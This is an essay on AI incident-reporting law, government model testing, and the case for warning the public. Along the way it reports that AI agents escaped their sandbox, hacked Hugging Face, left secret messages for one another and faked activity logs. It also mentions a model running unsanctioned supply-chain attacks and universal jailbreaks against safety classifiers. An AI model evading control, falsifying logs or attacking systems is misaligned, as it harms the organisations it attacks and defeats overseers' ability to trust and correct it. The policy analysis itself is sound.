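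The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition is broader than California's in that serious property damage can count even when it is well below $1 billion. But it still requires harm, so a near miss doesn't qualify.

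Article 55 sets no fixed deadline for reporting, but Commitment 9 of the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that companies can follow to show compliance, sets several. The first report is due within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Each period starts when the company learns that its model was involved. The company must then file updates while the incident is unresolved and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025, but Meta declined.

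Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Providers must report serious incidents to a national market surveillance authority within 15 days, or sooner for deaths and disruption to critical infrastructure. This requirement was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, to December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Article 73 has little to apply to until then. Even after that, it would rarely cover an AI agent in a company's own laboratory.

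Article 78 requires EU officials to keep what they receive confidential, to protect interests including trade secrets, security and investigations. A citizen can request documents from the Commission under the EU's general access law, which has exceptions for commercial interests and investigations unless an overriding public interest justifies disclosure. In principle, this is better than the blanket exemptions in the American states, but the Commission would not give even the date of OpenAI's report about the German wiki.

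Commitment 10 of the Code requires companies to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and of their reports on individual models, where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They don't have to publish their incident reports.

| Regime | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour rule, an appropriate authority | Anonymised annual summary from 2027; no right to the reports |
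| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | As in California | As in California | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief; same 24-hour rule | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Anonymised annual summary from 2028; no right to the reports |
| Illinois SB 315, from 1 January 2027 | As in California | As in California | 72 hours from reasonable belief; same 24-hour rule | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Anonymised annual summary by 2029; redacted audits from 2028; no right to the reports |
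| EU AI Act, Article 55, enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | No duty to publish reports; access requests subject to exceptions |
| EU Code of Practice, Commitment 9, voluntary | Companies that signed | Serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, by type | As for Article 55 | As for Article 55 |
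| EU AI Act, Article 73, largely waiting on the postponed high-risk rules | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authority | No duty to publish reports |

### Did the Hugging Face breach count?

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was the first real test of these definitions. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, said that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The office later told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

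KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives two reasons why the escape fell outside the law, SB 53. The law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The second reason is too broad. SB 53 excludes evaluations only from its reporting trigger for deception, and only where the evaluation was "designed to elicit this behavior".

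Most of the triggers clearly don't apply. Nobody died or was injured, which rules out the triggers for stolen weights and for loss of control, even though OpenAI had plainly lost control of its agents. The agents did carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, a kind of conduct that SB 53 associates with catastrophic risk, but the damage was far below the $1 billion threshold.

The deception trigger is a much closer call. According to Mission Local, METR's report found that the agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, so the exclusion for evaluations that elicit deception seems unlikely to apply. Reasonable people could still disagree about whether the deception showed "materially increased catastrophic risk", but agents falsifying logs while attacking another company seems like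 decent evidence that it did. Snow answered 16 days before METR and OpenAI published their full reports. His conclusion may still be correct, but the case was closer than his answer made it sound.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". This uncertainty results from the law's design, because companies decide for themselves whether an incident qualifies and their reports are exempt from public records requests. Legislators therefore can't easily tell whether a year with few reports had few incidents or whether companies read the definition narrowly.

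The breach's status under EU law is also disputed. OpenAI notified EU authorities, according to GovAI, but a company can report something without being required to. Hennis (2026) raised this possibility about one of OpenAI's filings in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*.

Much of the dispute is over whether the AI Act applies to unreleased models. Huxiu sets out the argument that it doesn't. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and a company becomes a provider by placing a model on the market. The duties in Article 55 may therefore not apply to a laboratory that is still testing a model or does not intend to sell it.

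There are two decent replies. First, Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks from the "development" of their models, as well as from their sale and use, which would be odd if nothing before release mattered. Second, the unreleased model wasn't the only one involved. KQED quotes OpenAI's statement that the models included GPT-5.6 Sol "and an even more capable pre-release model", which suggests that Sol was already on the market. The case that the Act covers Sol is therefore fairly strong, and stronger than the case for the unreleased model, although OpenAI could answer that it was testing a version of Sol with reduced safeguards that no customer could use.

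Even if the Act applies, someone has to decide whether the harm was serious. The Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, a category that fits the episode better than anything in the Act's own definition. OpenAI linked its models to Hugging Face on 20 July, so the deadline would have fallen on about 25 July, four days after OpenAI told the public.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August, according to Mätzler. Huxiu reports that more than 30 providers received them and that the Commission hasn't published the full list. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a report by Euronews, links the requests sent to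 OpenAI and Anthropic with the Hugging Face breach and the three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July. The companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient.

Lawyers still disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, as Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. The inquiry is about how the companies manage risk, though it may also settle this question. The AI Office could learn much more about both breaches from the inquiry without any new information reaching the public.

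### Proposals to widen the definitions

OpenAI now wants California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. Wiener has an obvious interest in saying so, but SB 1047 would have required third-party audits, and a company would have found it harder to limit what a legally required auditor could examine.

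Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". This is only partly true. The law requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year only to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. This requirement excludes the definition of a critical safety incident, which did not cover the breach. Legislators can still amend that definition, but the law doesn't require anyone to review it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a guide to implementing laws like SB 53, also concludes that California needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

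GovAI's brief has the most specific proposals. It would extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Under those rules, the Hugging Face breach would be reportable whether or not anyone was hurt. The German wiki incident, Anthropic's break-ins and the agents' activity that OpenAI staff noticed in May would very probably be reportable too.

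The obvious drawback of requiring near-miss reports is their volume. Johnson reported that many researchers suspect hundreds or thousands of similar escapes happened during the summer. If every agent that probes the edge of its sandbox generates a report, an emergency management office without AI specialists will struggle to find the ones that matter. Legislators would need to define near misses carefully and probably allow a short form for minor ones. Still, too many reports would be better than too few. California's threshold was so high that the first publicly known case of frontier models breaking into another company on their own initiative didn't meet it.

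GovAI also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. The EU doesn't require these. METR and Redwood had to accept OpenAI's terms for examining the Hugging Face breach, and Mission Local reports that they also agreed not to examine how effective the company's safeguards were or how well it had investigated. An investigator with legal powers could have asked what OpenAI knew in May.

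To make such investigations possible, GovAI recommends specifying which data developers must preserve and creating a more reliable way to trace an agent to the company running it. Hugging Face spent several days not knowing who had attacked it, which reliable tracing would have prevented. GovAI also recommends piloting safe harbours, requiring developers to make plans for fixing failures, and ensuring that the whole industry learns the lessons.

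Under these recommendations, officials would receive more reports and rival developers would learn from one another's failures, but none of them would require anyone to inform the public. People in California would still depend on an anonymised annual summary unless the state also changed its publication rules.

### Federal demands and international plans

The United States has no general federal duty to disclose dangerous AI behaviour, to the public or to a regulator. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) reviews other laws that might apply. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal information, and some federal laws add similar duties in health care and finance.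 Regulators can also pursue a company that misleads consumers about safety.

Laws that protect shareholders and people whose data has leaked can force companies to disclose information publicly, which the AI reporting laws mostly can't. But an agent that escapes its sandbox, spends a week on another company's servers and takes no personal data may trigger none of them. Merken and Scarcella point out that a company that finds alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear obligation to make it public. One bill in Congress, which its sponsor calls a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill", would require companies to report behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight.

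The executive branch has relied on the demand for immediate disclosure from the White House's Super Intelligence Force and on the voluntary practices from NIST, NSA and CISA. The agencies' guidance has a better definition than any of the statutes because it covers near misses and uninstructed actions that hurt nobody. It could also gain legal force, because the three state laws let officials approve a federal "guidance document" as a substitute for their own reporting rules if its standards are at least substantially equivalent. A developer that opted in would then break state law by ignoring the guidance. This would fix the definition indirectly, but officials, not the public, would still hold the reports.

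Information Age reported in November that Australia's government is planning tougher rules for AI after the Medicare breach. The breach shows what such a law would need to contain. Under a working 72-hour rule, OpenAI would have emailed Services Australia almost four weeks earlier. The American definition of an incident would not have covered the breach, because nobody died and the damage was small. A duty on companies alone would not have shortened the 14 days between the email and the prime minister's announcement.

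In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement called the "Manchester Compact". It would cover disclosure of risks and incidents, human oversight and independent checks. Governments could meet a disclosure commitment by sharing reports only among themselves, so the public would not necessarily see them.

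After a summit in September 2026, Washington announced that the United States and China had agreed on a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel could be very valuable if an AI agent from one country broke into the other's military networks and officials needed to explain quickly that it wasn't an attack. It would also be odd for citizens, since officials in Beijing could hear about an American control incident before the American public did.

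### Whether any government has to warn its public

None of these AI laws requires a government to tell the public about a particular warning sign. The state offices must review the reports they receive and produce an annual summary. They may pass reports to other parts of government, but they don't have to tell hospitals or banks that might be at risk.

Officials may well be allowed to warn the public. The exemptions from records laws remove the public's right to demand an incident report, but they don't forbid officials to speak. Article 78 of the EU's AI Act expressly preserves the authorities' ability to issue warnings. An official who believed that people were in danger could probably find a lawful way to say so in any of these places. However, no rule requires officials to speak up, and those who do risk angering the company and being accused of causing alarm.

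The EU's general law on product safety checks, which the AI Act extends to AI systems, comes closest to imposing a duty to inform the public. National authorities must withdraw or restrict a dangerous product and ensure that the public is informed, but only if the company has failed to correct it. The law covers systems on the market, so it wouldn't have applied to an agent inside OpenAI's research network.

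No AI reporting law therefore required Albanese to announce the Medicare breach or AISI to report on its own tests. A future prime minister who received a similar email from OpenAI could have the portal repaired without telling the public.

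## What governments publish about dangerous capabilities

If a government tester finds a dangerous capability in an unreleased model, there is no victim to report it and there may be no evidence of it outside the laboratory, so the public will probably learn of it only if the tester or the company decides to publish the finding. Few laws require either to do so before the model is released.

### How government testers get access

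Testers need a company's cooperation to examine an unreleased model, because the model runs on computers that the company controls. In Britain this cooperation is voluntary. Chris Elmore, a foreign office minister, told an MP in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), a written answer of 3 December, that AISI "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment". But in September, Ruberry (2026) had reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the British institute. Elmore's statement may be true of most models, but he did not mention this refusal by a leading developer three months earlier.

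After the Hugging Face breach, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister to ask whether the government still thought voluntary commitments were sufficient and whether developers' testing before release was robust enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

Companies benefit from cooperating with governments. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests. The testers found several ways around them, including universal jailbreaks, which work on almost any forbidden request. The companies used the results to strengthen the filters.

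American testers have also relied on agreements. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to give the Commerce Department's AI institute access to major new models before and after release. In September 2026 AI companies signed a White House accord and promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that President Trump called the accord "morally binding", which suggests that no court could enforce it. The White House task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting in October.

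David Krueger worries that METR needs companies' goodwill to keep its access, and the same concern applies to government testers. Because a company can withhold its next model, it can influence what testers publish about the last one without a formal veto. It's hard to say how often testers hold back, because readers can't see what they leave out. AISI has published unflattering results about models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, so the pressure can't be overwhelming.

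### Britain

The AI Safety Institute, as AISI was then called, set out its publication policy in 2024. It keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can manipulate the tests. It aims to publish "a select portion" of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive or national security information.

The secrecy about methods is easy to defend, since a developer that knew the test questions could train a model to pass. The policy on results is harder to defend because, without a published rule for choosing which results to release, readers can't tell whether an unpublished result was dull or alarming. The restriction on proprietary information mainly protects companies, which could describe almost anything about an unreleased model as proprietary.

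The AI Security Institute (AISI) published some results early on, including tests of four large language models from major companies, which it didn't name. But for about two years it didn't publish most of its findings. *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* acknowledged that AISI had "primarily shared our results within government channels and with AI companies". By then it had tested more than 30 models.

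The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, was its first public analysis of what those tests showed over time. Models could complete about half of the hacking tasks that AISI rated as apprentice level, compared with about a tenth in early 2024. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) notes that the results were aggregated to show broad trends. Aggregated results are enough for a hospital deciding whether to spend more on security, but they are much less useful to a hospital choosing between two AI products, or to a voter who wants to know whether one company is more careless than the others.

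Officials and companies are told more than the public. According to a UK government factsheet, AISI's findings inform its daily dealings with AI companies, national security partners and foreign counterparts. Companies need the details to repair their safeguards, which justifies some of this difference but doesn't explain why the public had to wait two years for a trend line that contained no secrets.

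AISI has since become more specific. In April 2026 it published an evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that the public couldn't use. One test was a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average. AISI warned that the simulated network had no active defenders, so the result didn't show that the model could break into a well-defended company.

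This is a good example of how to publish a capability finding. AISI named the system, gave a number that security staff could understand and explained the main limitation, without teaching anyone how to carry out the attack. But Anthropic had already announced that the model was unusually good at hacking, so AISI was confirming something the company had chosen to disclose. Publishing a finding that the company wanted to keep quiet would be a harder test of AISI's openness.

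An evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra comes closer to that. On 28 September 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that in simulations the model carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had. In a supply-chain attack, someone plants malicious code in software that other people then install. AISI had reason to look for this because an agent in one of its own tests had tried it on a real project in July. The comparison with earlier models is probably the most useful part. It's hard to know what a rate of misbehaviour in a simulation means for the real world, but a rise from one model to the next suggests OpenAI's training was not fixing the problem.

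### The United States

AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST in the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025. Charnock and colleagues still call it CAISI in 2026.

Under its old name, the centre published evaluations of American models. It had signed a memorandum on joint testing with the AI Security Institute, and in late 2024 the two published reports on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1. They had tested both models before release but published the reports afterwards.

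The full evaluations that CAISI published in 2025, after its name changed, were of Chinese models. The first, in September, covered several models from DeepSeek. When testers used a common jailbreak, one of them complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Lutnick cited the evaluation as evidence that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. CAISI later evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking.

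The evaluations published that year focused on foreign models and used American models mainly as a better-behaved comparison. The reason may have been practical, since anyone can download the Chinese models, so CAISI needed no agreement with their developers and had no confidential information to protect. But the government also had a commercial and political interest in making Chinese models look bad. Even if the DeepSeek figures are accurate, they could give the public a distorted picture, because people can't compare them with the findings about American models that CAISI did not publish.

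Americans learned about some weaknesses in American models, such as the flaws in the classifiers, largely from the companies' own accounts of problems they had worked with the testers to fix. Companies have more reason to publish such accounts than to disclose a dangerous capability they can't remove.

Britain has less of this conflict of interest. Most leading developers are American or Chinese, so an embarrassing result rarely hurts a British company, although Google DeepMind is based in London.

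### The report that NIST didn't publish

NIST has also withheld a finished report on a red-teaming exercise, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. At a security conference in Virginia in October 2024, a few dozen researchers spent two days attacking several AI systems and found 139 new ways to make them misbehave, for example by leaking personal data or producing misinformation. They also found shortcomings in a NIST framework that companies were supposed to use for testing AI. Wired reported in August 2025 that NIST had completed the report near the end of the Biden administration and never released it. Wired's unnamed sources said it was one of several AI documents that NIST held back for fear of clashing with the incoming Trump administration.

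If the sources are right, NIST withheld the report for political rather than safety reasons. A list of 139 working attacks might have justified some redactions, but the criticism of the framework could hardly have helped an attacker, and it would have helped companies test their products better. The sources are anonymous, so the motive is less certain than the fact that NIST never published the report.

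It's also unusual that anyone found out. Dozens of people from outside the government had taken part and knew there should be a report. If five officials with security clearances had run a similar test on an unreleased model, far fewer people would have wondered what happened to the results. The number of known cases is therefore very weak evidence of how often governments withhold findings.

The same problem affects comparisons between countries. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed how ready 24 countries were to govern frontier AI. Most were relatively strong on institutions but weaker on technical evaluation and on verifying what companies do. The assessment used public information, so a government that tests models in secret could score about the same as one that doesn't test them. Citizens trying to judge whether their government is managing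 the danger would also find it hard to distinguish the two.

### METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic

Most published evaluations give readers little idea of how much is missing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, is clearer about what is missing. METR is a nonprofit, but it also works with AISI and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office. The speedup matters for safety because a company whose models help build their successors could produce dangerous capabilities faster than outsiders can test for them.

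Bot Mutiny reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with a combined effort equal to about two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

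Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR reported that it could share its highest-level conclusions freely but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

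Anthropic had redacted much less from earlier work. In March, METR (2026) reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by one of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic had cut five passages from the public version. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, found no important redactions beyond those noted in the text. The subject of the November assessment probably explains the difference. Evidence about how quickly a company's research is advancing, and why, also describes its trade secrets. If AI research by AI systems is one of the most important things to warn the public about, companies will have the strongest commercial reasons to withhold the evidence the public most needs.

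### What a reader can and can't check

The main unredacted evidence is a trend in benchmark scores. Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score per model. METR estimated that these scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval makes the estimate look firmer than it is. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it covers uncertainty about each model's score but not about which models belong in the analysis. Under other assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Someone with only the public evidence could reasonably believe either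 that Anthropic had barely sped up or that it had nearly tripled its pace.

METR's confidence in "about twice" is therefore based partly on evidence that nobody else can examine. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks METR is implying that the redacted evidence is stronger than the public evidence. This is plausible, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations", so other experts might have read it differently.

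The 80% figure is even harder to check. METR called it a subjective estimate with substantial uncertainty, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. Mowshowitz also notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop research from accelerating further. Readers therefore can't see the most direct evidence on whether the pace will double again.

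According to Brinsa, METR got more access than it expected, but Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR relied on records and interviews and did not try the unreleased models itself. If Anthropic's records had omitted something important, METR might not have noticed.

Readers can still learn a lot from how METR handled the redactions. It listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some of the redactions were difficult to describe without revealing what they hid. Readers can also consider METR's record. In May, METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that was weak evidence. An evaluator that has publicly criticised a company deserves more trust when it reports something the public can't verify.

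Anthropic's August risk report provides the best argument for letting an outsider read both the public and private versions of a document. Brinsa compares the two. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

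The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but it sounded firm even though the company had serious doubts. This mattered because Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Readers who had only the public version could not have recognized that possibility.

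Even a trustworthy evaluator can't fully replace published evidence. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), which Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote in a personal capacity, argues that the science of losing control of AI is too young for anyone to simply "verify" a company's claims. She writes that there are no settled methods, and that companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. An accountant can report that a company's books are in order because accountants largely agree on what that means, but an AI evaluator who reports that a risk is low is giving an opinion, and other experts need the evidence to judge it.

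Anthropic could probably have shown readers more. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies publish sensitive figures as normalised summaries, such as changes in computing power relative to a baseline instead of the actual amounts. They also suggest giving some information to auditors and regulators first and publishing it after a short delay. These methods wouldn't work for every redaction, but many commercial secrets in AI lose their value within a year or so, and Anthropic could release that evidence then.

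### Parliament asks for the missing evidence

Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, asked Anthropic on 27 November 2026 for the full, unredacted assessment. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026). She described the redacted information as highly commercially sensitive and accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". She called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

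Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material but argued that Anthropic could still show it to a committee in private. In the United States, Mowshowitz goes further and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. He would still rather have a redacted assessment than none, and a company that expected to lose control of its secrets might well have refused to give METR access.

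Byrne has the better argument. Anthropic says it made the redactions because rivals could use the information, but a committee of MPs doesn't train AI models. Although each additional reader makes a leak more likely, the company could reduce that risk by letting members read a paper copy in a locked room. AISI could give MPs the technical help they would need to understand the evidence. If Anthropic won't show legislators the evidence even on those terms, the public will have to rely on METR's judgement about a development that Anthropic itself describes as serious.

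## The case for telling the public

Byrne wanted a committee of MPs to see Anthropic's evidence in private. Four main arguments support going further and telling everyone. People who face a serious risk are entitled to know about it. If they know, they may be able to protect themselves. Outsiders can catch officials who stay silent or get things wrong. And voters need to see the evidence to decide how fast AI should advance. Campaigners for transparency tend to treat these as a single argument, but the four support different kinds of disclosure, and an objection to one may not apply to the others.

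### Consent

The argument from consent starts from the ordinary view that putting people at serious risk without their agreement is wrong, or at least needs a very good excuse. People can't agree to a risk they have never heard of. Frontier AI developers put outsiders at risk, including many who never use their products. So a company or government that knows about the danger owes those people a warning.

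METR makes a version of this argument in a post about testing models before release. Such testing suits cars and toys because they mainly endanger the buyer. But a powerful model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company, because thieves might steal it, employees might misuse it, or it might pursue goals that nobody gave it. Companies that build such models in secret therefore put people at risk "without the public's knowledge or consent".

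Warning people about a risk doesn't mean they have consented to it. Someone in Canberra who reads about the Medicare breach can't opt out of the next one, and nobody has asked her to agree to it. Governments also allow many risks without asking each person, such as those from planes flying over houses.

This objection is right about consent in the strict sense, but people can be entitled to know about a danger they can't refuse. A doctor should tell a patient about an incurable illness even if the patient can do nothing about it. Someone who knows about a risk can also complain, sue or vote. The argument therefore still holds as a claim about what people are owed, but it doesn't settle when they should be told. METR itself compares dangerous capabilities to newly found software flaws, which responsible researchers don't announce immediately.

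### The Helsinki warning

People believe most strongly that the public is owed a warning when someone else has already received one. On 5 December 1988 an anonymous caller told the US embassy in Helsinki that a Finnish woman would carry a bomb onto a Pan Am flight from Frankfurt to the United States within two weeks. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulated airline security, issued a bulletin, and the State Department forwarded it to embassies. On 21 December a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103, which had started in Frankfurt, over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 259 people on board and 11 on the ground.

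A week earlier, the US embassy in Moscow had posted the warning on its notice boards. When this became public, many people concluded that the government had warned its own staff and let everyone else fly. The Los Angeles Times (1988) wrote that a dozen embassy employees had reportedly changed their plans.

The President's Commission on Aviation Security and Terrorism (1990), which investigated the bombing, found that this was mostly wrong. The notice was available to most of the roughly 2,000 Americans in Moscow, including journalists, who published nothing about it before the bombing. Gilbert (2023), in *Pan Am 103 and the Birth of No Double Standard*, recalls that the embassy's press office, where he worked, made sure a copy went up in the cafeteria that reporters and business people used. The Commission found only one person who changed flights because of the warning, a contractor who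 had no booking on Flight 103. Finnish police had decided by 10 December that the call wasn't credible, and every government that investigated the call concluded that it was unrelated to the bombing.

Still, the families had good reason to be angry. Officials took the threat seriously when they circulated it. Thousands of government employees around the world saw the bulletin, but passengers in Frankfurt and London heard nothing about it. Raymond Smith, a diplomat at the Moscow embassy, told the Commission that he would have wanted his own family to know, and that he had then asked himself "what right do I have to use this information" without making it available to others.

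The Commission concluded that officials should either restrict a threat warning to people who need it for intelligence or security work, or make it public. Congress agreed, and under the U.S. Code's *Information about threats to civil aviation*, officials may limit a warning to selected travellers only if the threat applies to no one else. The State Department then extended the principle beyond aviation with the "no double standard" policy described in its *Consular Information Program, Messages for U.S. Citizens, and the No Double Standard* (2012). If the department tells official Americans abroad about a danger that private citizens also face, it should generally tell the private citizens too.

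The policy is fair because it bans selective warnings, but a government can comply with it by warning nobody. The department instructs embassies not to share information about a threat beyond those with a "need to know", partly so that they don't breach the policy by accident. Congress also told officials to minimise the number of people with access to threat information.

The policy also needs some adjustment for AI. If a government learns that a new model can break into hospital networks and disconnects its own vulnerable systems without telling private clinics, it repeats what people thought had happened in Moscow. But OpenAI was right to tell Services Australia about the Medicare breach before telling the public, because the agency needed the information to repair its portal. The State Department makes a similar exception for people who can help counter a threat.

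Cybersecurity blurs this distinction, since a bank that patches its software is both fixing the flaw and protecting itself. Giving banks a few weeks' head start seems reasonable if a public warning would help attackers before the banks could patch, but a permanent head start is a double standard. The Commission criticised something similar in 1990. A State Department electronic bulletin board gave free security information to American companies with substantial business abroad but not to individual travellers, and the Commission wanted the public to have access to the same material. Private channels for AI findings deserve the same criticism if they include big companies but permanently exclude the small clinics and firms that face the same danger.

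### Self-protection

A more practical argument is that people can guard only against dangers they know about, and they can reduce some of the dangers from AI by their own actions. On this view, the government should tell people about warning signs if taking precautions would burden them less than the harm those precautions are likely to prevent.

Airline passengers act on warnings when they have an alternative. In December 1989 Northwest Airlines received an anonymous bomb threat against a flight from Paris to Detroit. After the Swedish press learned of it, the airline confirmed the threat and let passengers rebook without penalty. Only a small fraction of the roughly 130 people with reservations took the flight, which landed safely. In Moscow, the embassy's notice reminded readers that they still had to use an American airline, and Pan Am was the only one that flew there. Both threats were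 apparently empty, so neither warning saved anybody. But the difference suggests that officials should tell people both what the danger is and what they can do about it, and should make it easy to do.

The Commission proposed that officials should tell travellers about a threat that is credible and specific enough to help them avoid it, if the authorities can't be sure of stopping it. In its example, reliable intelligence shows that terrorists plan to bomb one airline's flights from Madrid to New York some time in the next month. Security staff probably wouldn't find the bomb, and cancelling every flight would ground about 50 planes. The Commission would tell the public and let people choose whether to fly.

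Findings about frontier AI are often credible and hard to counter, but they are rarely as specific as a warning about one airline for one month. A passenger can act on that warning by avoiding the airline, while almost nobody can avoid the internet. How much a person can do in response depends heavily on the finding.

| Warning sign | What an ordinary person could do | Who could do more |
|---|---|---|
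| A model can exploit flaws in common software | Install updates and turn on two-step login | Hospitals, banks and software makers |
| A model can produce convincing fake photographs | Stop trusting unverified images | Newspapers and election officials |
| An agent breaks into a website during a test | Change passwords, if the site held their data | The site's owner and other AI developers |
| A model gives expert help with biological weapons | Almost nothing | Vaccine developers and firms that screen orders for DNA |
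| AI speeds up a company's own research | Very little, except through politics | Legislators and regulators |

METR gives the example of a model that can make fake photographs. People who know that a company has such a model can be suitably suspicious of photographs, which makes them harder to fool.

The argument for telling the public is hardest to make for findings about biological weapons. If ordinary people can do almost nothing about a finding, a warning may only frighten them, and officials could get most of the benefit by telling specialists. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* gives specialists roughly the same priority, arguing that such a finding must reach biosecurity experts and government officials immediately.

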